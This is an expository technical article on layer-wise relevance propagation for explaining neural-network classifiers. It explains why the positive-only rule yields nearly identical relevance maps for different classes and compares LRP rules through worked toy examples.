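# Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and its class-insensitivity problem

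## What a relevance map is and what it means for it to depend on the class

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network. It starts from the network's score for that output, such as the score for "zebra" on a photograph, and passes this score backwards through the network, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share of it. These shares make up the relevance map. Researchers have made such maps for photographs, brain scans, text documents and recordings of how people walk, usually to check what a network bases its decisions on.

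A network that distinguishes a thousand classes computes a thousand scores, and LRP can produce a map for each. Maps for different classes should differ wherever the network relies on different parts of the image. But they barely differ under the positive-only rule, which became popular for image networks and passes relevance back only along connections that raised a neuron's value. Some closely related rules have the same problem, but other LRP rules produce maps that do change with the class.

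### Logits and softmax

An image classifier takes in the brightness of each pixel in each colour channel and returns one number per class. It computes these numbers through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values from the layer below by its weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. In most of the networks considered here, this function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(s) = max(0, s), which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. A neuron whose output is zero contributes nothing to the layer above.

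The last layer normally has no ReLU, so its outputs can be negative. These outputs are the logits, one for each class. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. For a class c with logit z_c the probability is

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k),

where the sum runs over all classes.

Suppose a network with three classes is given a photograph with a zebra on the left and an elephant on the right, and gives logits of 12 for "zebra", 9 for "elephant" and −3 for "sofa". Softmax turns these into probabilities of roughly 0.953, 0.047 and less than one in a million. The elephant's probability is low although its logit is high, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and a lead of 3 multiplies the odds by about 20. A feature that raises every logit by the same amount therefore leaves all the probabilities unchanged, as Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues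 (2016) point out in *Not Just a Black Box*.

Explanations usually start from the logit and leave softmax out. Shrikumar and colleagues give a practical reason. In their example, two inputs are added and the sum goes through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and returns 0.5 at zero. With inputs of 100 and 0, the output rises by 0.5 and the first input gets all the credit. With inputs of 100 and 100, the output rises by the same 0.5, so each input gets 0.25. The first input now looks half as important, although it hasn't changed. If we explain the sum before the sigmoid instead, the first input contributes 100 in both cases.

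### Heatmaps and gradient times input

LRP is a feature attribution method. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe an attribution as a vector with one entry per input feature that distributes credit or blame for a prediction. When there are several classes, the method distributes the logit of one target class, so the user must choose a class first. The entries form a heatmap when they are arranged in the shape of the image and coloured. Red usually marks features that raise the target output and blue marks features that lower it, as in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017).

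*Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* introduces LRP by starting from a linear model, which needs no special explanation method. The score for class c is Σ_i w_ic x_i + b_c, where x_i is the value of feature i, w_ic is its weight for class c and b_c is a constant, so feature i contributes exactly w_ic x_i. Each class has its own weights and therefore its own relevance map.

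A deep network has no single weight that leads from a pixel to a class. The simplest substitute is the derivative of the logit with respect to the pixel, which measures how fast the logit changes when the pixel changes slightly. Multiplying it by the pixel's value yields the attribution known as gradient times input:

R_i(c) = x_i · ∂z_c/∂x_i.

R_i(c) is the score of feature i when c is the target class. Shrikumar and colleagues interpret the product as a first-order estimate of how much the output would decrease if the input were set to zero.

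Multiplying the derivative by the input can change which inputs look important. Ancona and colleagues use a linear model of an investor's capital after ten years, 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment looks far more important. But if the investor puts 100,000 into the first and 1,000 into the second, the products are 105,000 and 10,000, and most of the final capital comes from the first. The product measures how much each investment contributes to the total, rather than how sensitive the total is to small changes in it. These contributions are exact in a linear model but only estimates in a deep network, because ReLUs switch on and off as the input moves towards zero. The maps for deep networks also tend to look noisy.

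### Layer-wise relevance propagation

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) proposed a different way to turn a logit into pixel scores. The procedure starts by setting the relevance of the target's output neuron to the target logit and that of all other output neurons to zero. Each neuron then divides its relevance among the neurons that fed it, each of those adds up what it receives, and the process repeats down to the input. The total relevance stays the same throughout, so the pixel scores add up to the logit: Σ_i R_i(c) = z_c. (Biases disturb this slightly in practice.) Positive scores mark evidence for the class, and negative scores mark evidence against it. The target need not be the class that the network chose. Fraunhofer HHI's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, a page by the group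 that co-developed the method, mentions that one can compute a heatmap for any hypothetically possible prediction, and *What is relevant in a text document?* describes LRP as redistributing the score for each possible target class separately.

This description leaves open how a neuron divides its relevance because Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints, centred on conservation of the total, that different algorithms can satisfy with different results. To show how little conservation guarantees, they gave a counterexample in which a rule splits a linear classifier's score in proportion to the absolute size of each term. The shares add up correctly, but they all have the same sign as the score, so no feature can count as evidence against the prediction.

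LRP is therefore a family of rules. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) treats the choice of rule for each layer as a design decision that the user should justify. Much of the literature uses the name less precisely. In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) state that from a certain point on "LRP" means the positive-only rule. This is reasonable within one paper, but if a finding is quoted elsewhere without that notice, readers can easily mistake a result about one rule for a result about the whole method.

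### When two classes get the same map

The photograph of the zebra and the elephant is a good test case because both logits are high. Each class's map should assign more relevance to its own animal than to the other. The table below gives invented relevance scores for two methods in three regions of the picture. Both methods conserve relevance, so each row adds up to the logit.

| Method and target class | Zebra region | Elephant region | Grass | Sum |
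|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "zebra" | 10 | −1 | 3 | 12 |
| A, "elephant" | −3 | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| A, "sofa" | −2 | −2 | 1 | −3 |
| B, "zebra" | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| B, "elephant" | 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 9 |
| B, "sofa" | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −3 |

Method B assigns more relevance to the zebra than to the elephant even when the question is about the elephant. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, found similar behaviour on real photographs of zebras and African elephants, where the LRP maps for the two classes were the same and highlighted both animals. They concluded that LRP explanations do not discriminate between classes. Their experiment supports this conclusion only for the configuration they tested, which used the positive-only rule in every convolutional and fully connected layer except the first, where they used a variant for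 inputs with a bounded range.

A method is class-insensitive on an input x if there is one map r(x), the same for all classes, such that

R(c) = s_c · r(x) for every class c,

where s_c is a single number. For method B one can take r(x) = (6, 4, 2), with factors of 1 for "zebra", 0.75 for "elephant" and −0.25 for "sofa". If the method also conserves relevance, the logits fix these factors, because each map has to add up to its own logit. Anyone who has the zebra map and the list of logits can then write down the elephant map without running LRP again. The second map carries no information that the network's output did not already contain.

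The definition disregards scale because people who look at heatmaps never see it. Zheng and colleagues drop a normalising constant from their analysis because software rescales attributions to the range from 0 to 1 before displaying them. Dividing each of method B's first two maps by its largest entry turns both into (1, 0.67, 0.33). A negative factor is still visible, since it turns red into blue, but the pattern stays in the same place. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) make the same allowance in *When Explanations Lie*, their mathematical analysis of the positive-only rule. Once the effect they describe has fully set in, the choice of class can at most flip the sign of the map.

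Some published measures of class sensitivity fail in these cases. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) describes one that correlates the maps for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes and treats a correlation near or below zero as good. Method B's maps for "zebra" and "sofa" have a correlation of −1, so it would pass even though it draws the same picture every time. Measuring the distance between maps has a similar weakness. *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) reports that Deep Taylor Decomposition, a method closely related to the positive-only rule, gave two classes almost the same map when their logits had the same sign. In other examples, the class with the negative logit got a map of zeros, so the distance was large. But a map of zeros is still a multiple of the other map (zero times it), and it locates no evidence for either class.

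### Evidence that two classes share

Real maps match the definition only approximately, and they are harder to judge because maps for two classes can be similar for a good reason: the classes may depend on the same evidence. *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020) gives the example of a snow leopard whose face supports both "snow leopard" and "tiger". A faithful map for either class should mark the face. Grass may likewise support both "zebra" and "elephant", as in method A, where it adds 3 points for one and 2 for the other.

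Relevance maps for two classes can partly overlap, as Bach and colleagues found with handwritten digits. They computed maps for images of a 3, once with "3" and once with "8" as the target, using the basic LRP rule, which shares relevance in proportion to signed contributions. The middle horizontal stroke counted in favour of both digits. The empty space on the left, where an 8 would close its loops, counted in favour of "3" and against "8", so neither map is a scaled copy of the other. This shows that LRP maps can depend on the class, but the networks were small and the images simple, so the result does not establish that the basic rule gives useful maps for large photographs.

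Whether a map should include shared evidence depends on what the user wants to know. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) separates pointwise explanations, which answer why the model predicted this class, from contrastive ones, which answer why it predicted this class and not that one. Standard LRP is pointwise because it explains one logit, so the grass belongs in both maps even though it does little to decide between the animals. For the contrastive question, the natural quantity to explain is the difference between two logits. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) uses this difference to distinguish concepts that support both classes, concepts that matter to only one, and concepts that favour one class at the other's expense. Class-insensitivity is a failure even by the milder pointwise standard, because "elephant" gets the same map as "zebra" when the elephant logit came from different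 evidence.

Calling two near-identical maps a failure therefore requires independent reason to think that the network used different evidence for the two classes. In a linear model, one can check the weights, because the maps for two classes are multiples of each other only if the two classes' weights on the nonzero features are too. In a deep network, one can cover part of the image and run the network again. If a grey patch over the zebra lowers the zebra logit and hardly moves the elephant logit, the two scores depend on different pixels, and a method that returns the same map for both fails to show this difference. This check is rough because, as Ancona and colleagues warn, the result depends strongly on how many features one removes at once.

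*Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) instead builds the evidence into the image. It generates image features that each drive a different output, so the maps for those outputs should highlight different features. A stricter test uses a single feature that raises one output and contributes nothing to another. The map for the second output should not highlight that feature, even though there is nothing else in the image to highlight.

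Ordinary test images rarely reveal whether a map depends on the class. Sixt and colleagues note that MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet show a single class of object per image. A map that outlines whatever object is in the picture therefore looks correct, because the object nearly always matches the predicted class and few users ask for the map of an absent class. They add that when a map looks odd, users can easily blame the network, because there is no ground truth for the explanation. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, define class sensitivity as the ability to distinguish between competing labels on the same input, and find that many widely used saliency methods besides LRP gave nearly identical explanations whatever the label.

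## Computing a relevance map step by step

All LRP rules follow the same procedure and differ only in the formula that divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs. Whether two classes can get different maps depends on this formula.

### The procedure

LRP begins with an ordinary forward pass. The network processes the image, and the program stores the activation of every neuron, which is the value that the neuron passes on. For a neuron j with inputs a_i, weights w_ij and bias b_j, write

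z_ij = a_i w_ij, z_j = Σ_i z_ij + b_j, a_j = max(0, z_j).

Here z_ij is the contribution of input i, z_j is the sum before the ReLU, and a_j is the activation after it.

The next step is to set the starting relevance, which is usually the target class's logit at its output neuron and zero at all the others. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues start from the logit of the predicted class, but suggest the true class as an alternative when the network has made a mistake.

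The relevance then moves down one layer at a time. Bach and colleagues describe this in terms of messages. Neuron j, with relevance R_j, sends a message R_i←j to each of its inputs i, and the messages have to satisfy two equations:

Σ_i R_i←j = R_j and R_i = Σ_j R_i←j.

The first equation means that a neuron passes down exactly as much relevance as it has. The second means that its relevance is the sum of the messages it receives from the layer above. Adding up all the messages between two layers by sender gives the total relevance of the upper layer, and adding them up by receiver gives that of the lower layer. Both sums contain the same messages, so the two totals are equal and relevance is conserved. An LRP rule is a formula for these messages.

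A neuron's relevance passes through the ReLU unchanged, so the ReLU needs no separate formula. Bach and colleagues point out that the activation function doesn't affect how a neuron divides a given amount of relevance, so LRP also works with functions that have no derivative. But the function determines a_j, which affects how much relevance the neuron receives.

The program reads off the scores at the input. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, and Samek and colleagues add up their relevances to get one score. Bach and colleagues then divide the map by its largest absolute score to fit it into the range from −1 to 1. For several maps side by side, they found that dividing by a shared maximum can be more suitable because it preserves the relative sizes of the scores across maps. Some of the heatmaps that Samek and colleagues lay over computer-generated images show blurred absolute values.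 Taking absolute values makes evidence for a class look the same as evidence against it, so a comparison between classes should use the signed scores.

The procedure takes about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass, and each additional class requires only another backward pass. Samek and colleagues mention implementations that compute hundreds of maps per second on a graphics processor.

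### The three-neuron example

A very small network is enough to compare the rules by hand. Every layer has three neurons, and neuron i computes

2x(i) + x(i+1) − 2x(i+2),

where x(1), x(2) and x(3) are the values from the layer below. The indices wrap round, so x(4) is x(1) and x(5) is x(2). Written out, the three neurons compute

neuron 1: 2x(1) + x(2) − 2x(3)

neuron 2: 2x(2) + x(3) − 2x(1)

neuron 3: 2x(3) + x(1) − 2x(2)

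The network has no biases. All three inputs are 1, so each neuron in the first layer computes 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. The next layer also receives three ones, so every activation is 1, however many layers the network has.

Classes A, B and C correspond to top neurons 1, 2 and 3, and each logit is 1. The starting relevance is (1, 0, 0) for A, (0, 1, 0) for B and (0, 0, 1) for C. The logits are equal but depend on the inputs differently, so the maps should differ. In a network with one layer, input 3 lowers the logit for A, input 1 lowers it for B and input 2 lowers it for C. Because of the symmetry, the map for B is always the map for A shifted by one place.

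### LRP-0 and LRP-epsilon

LRP-0 gives each input a share equal to its contribution divided by the sum:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / z_j) R_j.

For class A, top neuron 1 has a relevance of 1, and its contributions of 2, 1 and −2 sum to 1, so the map one layer down is (2, 1, −2). Negative contributions keep their sign and full size. The two positive scores add up to 3, well above the logit, and the −2 brings the total back to 1.

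In the next layer down, all three neurons pass on relevance. Input 1 receives 2 × 2 from neuron 1, −2 × 1 from neuron 2 and 1 × (−2) from neuron 3, which adds up to 0. Repeating this calculation gives the following maps.

| Layers passed | Class A | Class B | Sum of each map | Sum of absolute scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, −2) | (−2, 2, 1) | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | (0, 8, −7) | (−7, 0, 8) | 1 | 15 |
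| 3 | (−23, 30, −6) | (−6, −23, 30) | 1 | 59 |
| 4 | (−112, 49, 64) | (64, −112, 49) | 1 | 225 |

The maps for A and B remain clearly different at every depth. After four layers, input 1 has a large negative score for A and a positive score for B. But the scores also grow quickly, because conservation fixes only their total and lets large positive and negative scores cancel. In deep image networks, the same cancellation makes LRP-0 maps look noisy. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) applied LRP-0 to every layer of VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier, and computed maps for a cat and a dog in the same photograph. Both maps were intricate and put most of their relevance in the same areas. So even when two maps differ numerically, a viewer may not be able to see the difference.

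LRP-epsilon adds a small positive number ε to the size of the denominator:

R_i = Σ_j z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) · R_j,

where sign(z_j) is 1 if z_j is zero or positive and −1 otherwise. Bach and colleagues introduced it because the shares under LRP-0 have no upper limit. Contributions of 5 and −4.9 add up to 0.1, so each unit of relevance that reaches this neuron turns into 50 and −49. With ε = 0.1 the shares are 25 and −24.5, and half of the relevance disappears.

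This danger is smaller than it looks in a ReLU network that uses LRP-0 throughout, since a neuron with a tiny activation also receives very little relevance from above. Ancona and colleagues make the same point with the ratio a_j / z_j, which never exceeds 1 for a ReLU. In a ReLU network, ε mainly damps weak neurons. An active neuron passes on z_j / (z_j + ε) of what it would pass on under LRP-0, which is half when z_j equals ε and about 99% when z_j is 100ε. Samek and colleagues describe the result as a sparser map, because neurons with weak or contradictory inputs lose most of their relevance.

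The effect of ε depends on the scale of the activations. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses 0.001. In the three-neuron example, where all activations are 1, a much larger ε of 0.25 multiplies the relevance by 0.8 in every layer. After four layers, the map for A is about (−45.9, 20.1, 26.2) and 59% of the logit is missing. The values in the map keep the same proportions because all the neurons are equally active and lose the same fraction of their relevance.

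### Separate shares for positive and negative contributions

The alpha-beta rule divides relevance separately over the two kinds of contribution:

R_i = Σ_j (α · z_ij⁺ / z_j⁺ − β · z_ij⁻ / z_j⁻) R_j, with α − β = 1.

A superscript plus keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, and a superscript minus does the reverse. The denominator z_j⁺ is the sum of the positive contributions to neuron j, and z_j⁻ is the sum of the negative ones. The bias counts toward the sum that matches its sign. Because all the terms in a denominator have the same sign, they cannot cancel, so neither fraction can exceed 1. Bach and colleagues proposed the rule as a stabiliser that, unlike ε, does not leak relevance.

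With α = 2 and β = 1, a neuron distributes twice its relevance among its positive contributions and the negative of its relevance among its negative ones, so the total is unchanged. For class A, the relevances after one layer are (4/3, 2/3, −1). The total size of the negative contributions no longer matters. If the −2 in the example were −0.01, its input would still receive −1.

Papers write this rule with two sign conventions. Bach and colleagues and Kohlbrenner and colleagues put a plus sign in front of β and require α + β = 1. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) does the same and gives α = 2 and β = −1 as the original choice, which is the same rule as α = 2 and β = 1 here. Copying β from one convention to the other requires changing its sign. Otherwise, inputs that lower a neuron's sum receive positive relevance from that neuron.

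The alpha-beta rule can also fail to conserve relevance when a neuron has no negative contributions, because the second fraction is then 0/0. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) adds a small ε to both denominators, as common software does, which makes this fraction zero. With no negative share to offset the positive one, the neuron passes on α times its relevance, so α = 2 doubles it.

Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the positive-only rule:

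R_i = Σ_j (z_ij⁺ / z_j⁺) R_j.

For class A, one layer gives the map (2/3, 1/3, 0). Input 3 lowered the logit by 2, but its score is 0. All the shares are positive or zero, so a positive logit can never produce a negative score. Researchers adopted the rule partly because they could derive it from the theory of deep Taylor decomposition.

Ignoring negative contributions can give relevance to an input that has no effect. Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both equal to 1, and two hidden neurons. Neuron h₁ computes x₁ + x₂, neuron h₂ computes x₁, and the output is h₁ − h₂. For nonnegative inputs, the output equals x₂ because x₁ cancels out. LRP-0 gives h₁ a relevance of 2 and h₂ a relevance of −1. Input x₁ receives 1 from h₁ and −1 from h₂, so its score is 0, and x₂ gets a score of 1. The positive-only rule gives all the relevance to h₁, which splits it evenly, so x₁ and x₂ both get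 0.5. Sarpong and Commey list it as a general weakness of LRP that some rules give nonzero relevance to a feature the output does not depend on.

A negative logit may also flip the signs of all the scores. Kohlbrenner and colleagues note that this can happen because the alpha-beta rule assumes positive activations, which the output layer does not guarantee. Suppose a logit of −3 comes from contributions of 1 and −4. LRP-0 returns (1, −4). The positive-only rule assigns the whole −3 to the only positive contribution and returns (−3, 0), so the one feature that supported the class appears as evidence against it.

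LRP-gamma, which Samek and colleagues credit to a 2019 overview by Grégoire Montavon and others, lies between LRP-0 and the positive-only rule. It increases the positive weights by a factor of 1 + γ and then shares relevance as LRP-0 does:

R_i = Σ_j [a_i (w_ij + γ w_ij⁺) / Σ_k a_k (w_kj + γ w_kj⁺)] R_j.

The sum over k includes the bias, treated as the weight from an extra neuron whose activation is always 1. With γ = 0 the rule is LRP-0, and it approaches the positive-only rule as γ grows. In the example, the modified contributions for A are 2(1 + γ), 1 + γ and −2, which add up to 1 + 3γ. A γ of 0.25 gives about (1.43, 0.71, −1.14), and a γ of 1 gives (1, 0.5, −0.5). The negative share shrinks as γ grows, but a stronger negative contribution still receives more negative relevance than a weaker one in the same neuron, and its size relative to the positive contributions still matters.

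### Rules for the input layer

LRP-gamma and the alpha-beta rule both assume inputs that are zero or positive. This holds after a ReLU but often fails for pixels, because many networks first subtract an average brightness from the image. LRP-0 gives no relevance to a pixel with value 0, even if the network relies on that part of the image being dark.

The bounded-input rule uses the lowest value l_i and the highest value h_i that pixel i can take:

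R_i = Σ_j [(x_i w_ij − l_i w_ij⁺ − h_i w_ij⁻) / Σ_k (x_k w_kj − l_k w_kj⁺ − h_k w_kj⁻)] R_j.

The numerator equals (x_i − l_i) w_ij⁺ + (x_i − h_i) w_ij⁻, and neither term can be negative. A pixel with a positive weight receives relevance for being above its minimum, and a pixel with a negative weight receives it for being below its maximum, so each score is relative to the pixel value that would make the logit lowest. If the inputs in the three-neuron example can range from 0 to 2, the numerators for A are 2, 1 and 2, and the map is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). Input 3 now has a positive score despite its weight of −2, because raising its value from 1 to 2 would lower the logit further.

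When pixels have no fixed range, the w² rule distributes relevance in proportion to the squared weights, regardless of the pixel values. For A, the resulting map is (4/9, 1/9, 4/9).

The flat rule ignores the weights too. It divides a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs:

R_i = Σ_j R_j / n_j,

where n_j is the number of inputs that neuron j has and the sum runs over the neurons that input i feeds. A neuron in a convolutional layer is connected only to a small patch of the layer below, so the flat rule spreads its relevance over that patch and makes the heatmap coarser. In a fully connected layer every neuron is connected to every input, and all the inputs would get the same score. Kohlbrenner and colleagues therefore consider the rule unsuitable for such layers.

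The following table collects the scores that each rule gives for class A through one layer.

| Rule | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 2 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| LRP-epsilon, ε = 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.8 | −1.6 | 0.8 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 1.33 | 0.67 | −1 | 1 |
| LRP-gamma, γ = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Positive-only | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |
| Bounded-input, range 0 to 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
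| Flat | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |

All but one of these maps conserve relevance exactly, yet the relevance of input 3 ranges from −2 to 0.4. Many programs use different rules in different layers of the same network.

### Biases, pooling and batch normalisation

The three-neuron example has no biases, but most real networks do. A bias adds to a neuron's sum without coming from any input, so its share of the relevance has nowhere to go. For LRP-0 with the bias in the denominator, Bach and colleagues calculate that the inputs of neuron j together receive

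R_j (1 − b_j / z_j).

A positive bias on an active neuron absorbs relevance, while a negative bias causes the inputs to receive more relevance in total than the neuron had. For example, if a neuron has a relevance of 1, contributions of 3 and 2, and a bias of −4, its sum is 1. Its inputs then receive 3 and 2, which together are five times the neuron's relevance.

One way to avoid this is to leave the bias out of the denominator, which gives the inputs 0.6 and 0.4. Bach and colleagues mention a second option, which is to keep the bias in the denominator and divide its share of −4 equally between the inputs, giving them 1 and 0. All three versions are called LRP-0 or something similar, so a paper should state which one it uses. The positive-only rule ignores a negative bias and would also give 0.6 and 0.4 here. It can lose relevance to a positive bias but never gains any. The bounded-input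 rule, as Samek and colleagues write it, leaves the bias out, so the first layer loses no relevance.

Pooling layers combine neighbouring activations into one number. Average pooling is a linear layer with equal, positive weights, and Samek and colleagues apply the ordinary rules to it. For max pooling, which passes on only the largest value, they give all the relevance to the input with that value. Bach and colleagues treat max pooling as the limit of a family of averages in which each input's share is proportional to its value raised to a power p. With values of 3 and 2, the larger input gets 60% of the relevance for p = 1, about 98% for p = 10 and all of it as p goes to infinity. Both kinds of pooling conserve relevance.

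Batch normalisation subtracts a mean from the values in a layer, divides by a standard deviation, multiplies by one learned number and adds another. After training, all four numbers are fixed, so the operation is equivalent to one multiplication and one addition. Samek and colleagues merge it into the neighbouring convolutional or fully connected layer before they run LRP, which leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

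Merging can still change the map. Suppose a neuron has contributions of 1 and −2, batch normalisation adds 3 to their sum, and the result, 2, has a relevance of 1. If we treat batch normalisation as a separate layer, its input is −1 and its bias is 3, so the positive-only rule gives all the relevance to the bias and none reaches the layers below. In the merged layer, the positive terms are 1 and 3, so the first input gets 0.25. Under LRP-0, the two inputs get 0.5 and −1 in both cases. Sarpong and Commey similarly warn that LRP treats equivalent implementations alike only for standard rules and certain architectures.

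The total relevance can therefore change through biases and stabilisers, and through the alpha-beta rule when a neuron lacks negative contributions. A simple test is to compare the sum of the finished map with the logit. A large gap means the pixel scores explain only part of the output or add up to more than it. A small gap is weaker evidence that each layer conserved relevance, since a gain in one layer can offset a loss in another.

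### Why LRP-0 equals gradient times input

In a ReLU network without biases, LRP-0 gives every input the score x_i · ∂z_c/∂x_i, which is gradient times input. Shrikumar and colleagues proved this by following relevance through two successive layers and showing that the activation in the middle cancels. The same idea works as an induction from the top of the network to the bottom. The claim is that in every layer

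R_i = a_i · ∂z_c/∂a_i.

At the output, the target neuron has relevance z_c, and the derivative of z_c with respect to itself is 1. The other output neurons have zero relevance, and the derivative of z_c with respect to each of them is zero, so the claim holds for the output layer.

Now suppose the claim holds for the neurons j of some layer, and write g_j for ∂z_c/∂a_j, so that R_j = a_j g_j. For the layer below, LRP-0 gives

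R_i = Σ_j (a_i w_ij / z_j) · a_j g_j = a_i Σ_j w_ij · (a_j / z_j) · g_j.

If z_j is positive, the ReLU leaves it unchanged, so a_j / z_j is 1. If z_j is negative, a_j is 0 and the ratio is 0. These are exactly the values of the ReLU's derivative. The output layer has no ReLU, and its ratio is always 1. By the chain rule, the sum over j is therefore ∂z_c/∂a_i, and R_i = a_i · ∂z_c/∂a_i. Repeating this step down to the input proves the claim. (A sum of exactly zero would require a division by zero. For a hidden neuron, one can set both the ratio and the derivative to zero.)

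The argument also holds for max pooling, because the derivative, like the relevance, goes only to the largest input. It holds with biases too, provided they stay in the denominator, since the proof uses only the ratio a_j / z_j. The map is then still gradient times input, but it no longer adds up to the logit. The result also explains why merging batch normalisation did not affect LRP-0. Gradients depend only on the function the network computes, which merging doesn't change.

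After four layers, LRP-0 gives input 1 a score of −112 for class A. This score matches the effect of a small change, since raising the input from 1 to 1.001 lowers the logit by 0.112. But it is a poor estimate of what the input contributes as a whole. Setting the input to 0 raises the logit from 1 to 30, rather than to the 113 implied by the score, because several neurons switch off along the way.

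Other activation functions break the equivalence. Ancona and colleagues show that LRP-epsilon still equals the input times a modified gradient, in which the ratio a_j / z_j replaces the derivative of the activation function. For the hyperbolic tangent, this ratio is the function's average slope between 0 and z_j, which is a reasonable substitute. But the sigmoid equals 0.5 at zero, so for z_j = 0.01 the ratio is about 50, while the slope is 0.25. In their experiments on handwritten digits, LRP-epsilon produced no meaningful maps for networks with sigmoid or softplus functions, and the relevance was concentrated on a few pixels. They suspect these large ratios are the cause.

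Because of this connection, software can compute LRP with the same automatic differentiation used for training. For LRP-0 in a ReLU network, gradient times input requires no division, so it avoids the instability that ε was meant to prevent. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that the positive-only rule can also be computed as gradient times input, with a modified forward function. One can replace each sum z_j with z_j⁺ · (z_j / z_j⁺) and treat the fraction in brackets as a constant during differentiation. The network's outputs stay the same, but the program differentiates only the positive part, and multiplying by the input gives the positive-only map. This map no longer comes from the gradient of the original network, so the proof for LRP-0 does not apply to it.

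### Linearity in the starting relevance

In each of these formulas, the factor that multiplies R_j depends on the weights and activations but not on the relevance itself. Sixt and colleagues therefore write a rule as a matrix. If Z_l is the matrix that carries relevance down through layer l, the map for a network with n layers is

R(input) = Z_1 Z_2 ⋯ Z_n · R(output).

The matrices depend on the image, through its activations, and on the choice of rules, but not on the class being explained. Changing the class changes only the starting relevance on the right, and the map is linear in that relevance. Doubling the starting relevance doubles every score, and starting from a mixture of classes gives the same mixture of their maps.

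Under LRP-0, the matrix for one layer of the three-neuron example has the columns (2, 1, −2), (−2, 2, 1) and (1, −2, 2). The product of four such matrices has the columns (−112, 49, 64), (64, −112, 49) and (49, 64, −112). These columns are the relevance maps for classes A, B and C. Starting with a relevance of 1 on A and 0.5 on B gives the map (−80, −7, 88.5), which is the first column plus half the second. Starting with 1 on all three classes gives (1, 1, 1), because the large positive and negative scores in each position add up to 1.

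Guided Backpropagation, a relative of LRP, sets negative values to zero as it passes scores backwards, and Sixt and colleagues note that this makes it nonlinear. Its map for a mixture of two classes may therefore differ from the same mixture of the two classes' maps.

For LRP with fixed rules, the map for class c is the logit z_c times column c of the product matrix. If two classes have nonzero logits, their maps are multiples of each other exactly when their columns are.

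## Why rules that keep only positive contributions were adopted

The positive-only rule ignores every negative contribution. Researchers accepted this loss partly because its maps of photographs looked much cleaner than gradient-based ones. A mathematical argument, deep Taylor decomposition, also seemed to show that the rule was the right one for ReLU layers.

### Noisy gradients and large scores

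LRP-0 equals gradient times input in a ReLU network, so it inherits the gradient's defects. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) describes one of them. As a network gets deeper, the gradients at two slightly different inputs become almost unrelated.

They showed this with untrained networks that map one number to another, with 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer. They computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, the derivatives looked like white noise, in which each value is independent of the one before.

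The gradients for two inputs become less correlated with depth because ReLUs switch on and off. The gradient is a sum over all the paths through the network on which every neuron is active. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input activates half the neurons in a layer and that two inputs have a quarter of the neurons active in common. A neuron that is active for one input is then active for the other half the time, so a path through L layers that is active for one input is also active for the other with probability 1/2^L. The correlation between the two gradients is also 1/2^L, which is below 0.1% after ten layers. It falls more slowly in residual networks, whose skip connections carry values past a layer unchanged. With batch normalisation, the correlation in these networks falls roughly as 1/√L.

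This analysis applies to networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease as a network learns. The analysis also compares gradients at different inputs, whereas a heatmap shows many pixels of a single input. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that shattering causes speckled heatmaps, though this is plausible.

Another problem with LRP-0 is that it can produce large positive and negative scores that cancel out. In the three-neuron example, the absolute values of the LRP-0 scores add up to 225 after four layers. With the positive-only rule, the absolute values add up to 1 at every depth, so no input can score more than the logit.

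In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) trained small networks to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. For a network with two layers of ReLU neurons, maps of the squared gradient were noisy and incomplete, while deep Taylor maps covered the whole digit. They then explained two ImageNet classifiers, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, using the bounded-input rule in the first layer and the positive-only rule in the others. These maps covered whole objects, including both frogs in one photograph, and left out most of the grass behind a motorcycle. The squared gradient put most of the relevance on a few pixels.

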